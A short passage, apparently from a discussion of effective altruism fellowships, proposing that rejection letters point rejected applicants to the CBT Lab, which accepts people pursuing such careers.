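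That would still leave out people who never get a fellowship place. The CBT Lab accepts people who are actively pursuing careers in effective altruism as well as those who already have one, so rejected applicants can join. Fellowships could easily mention the lab in their rejection letters.
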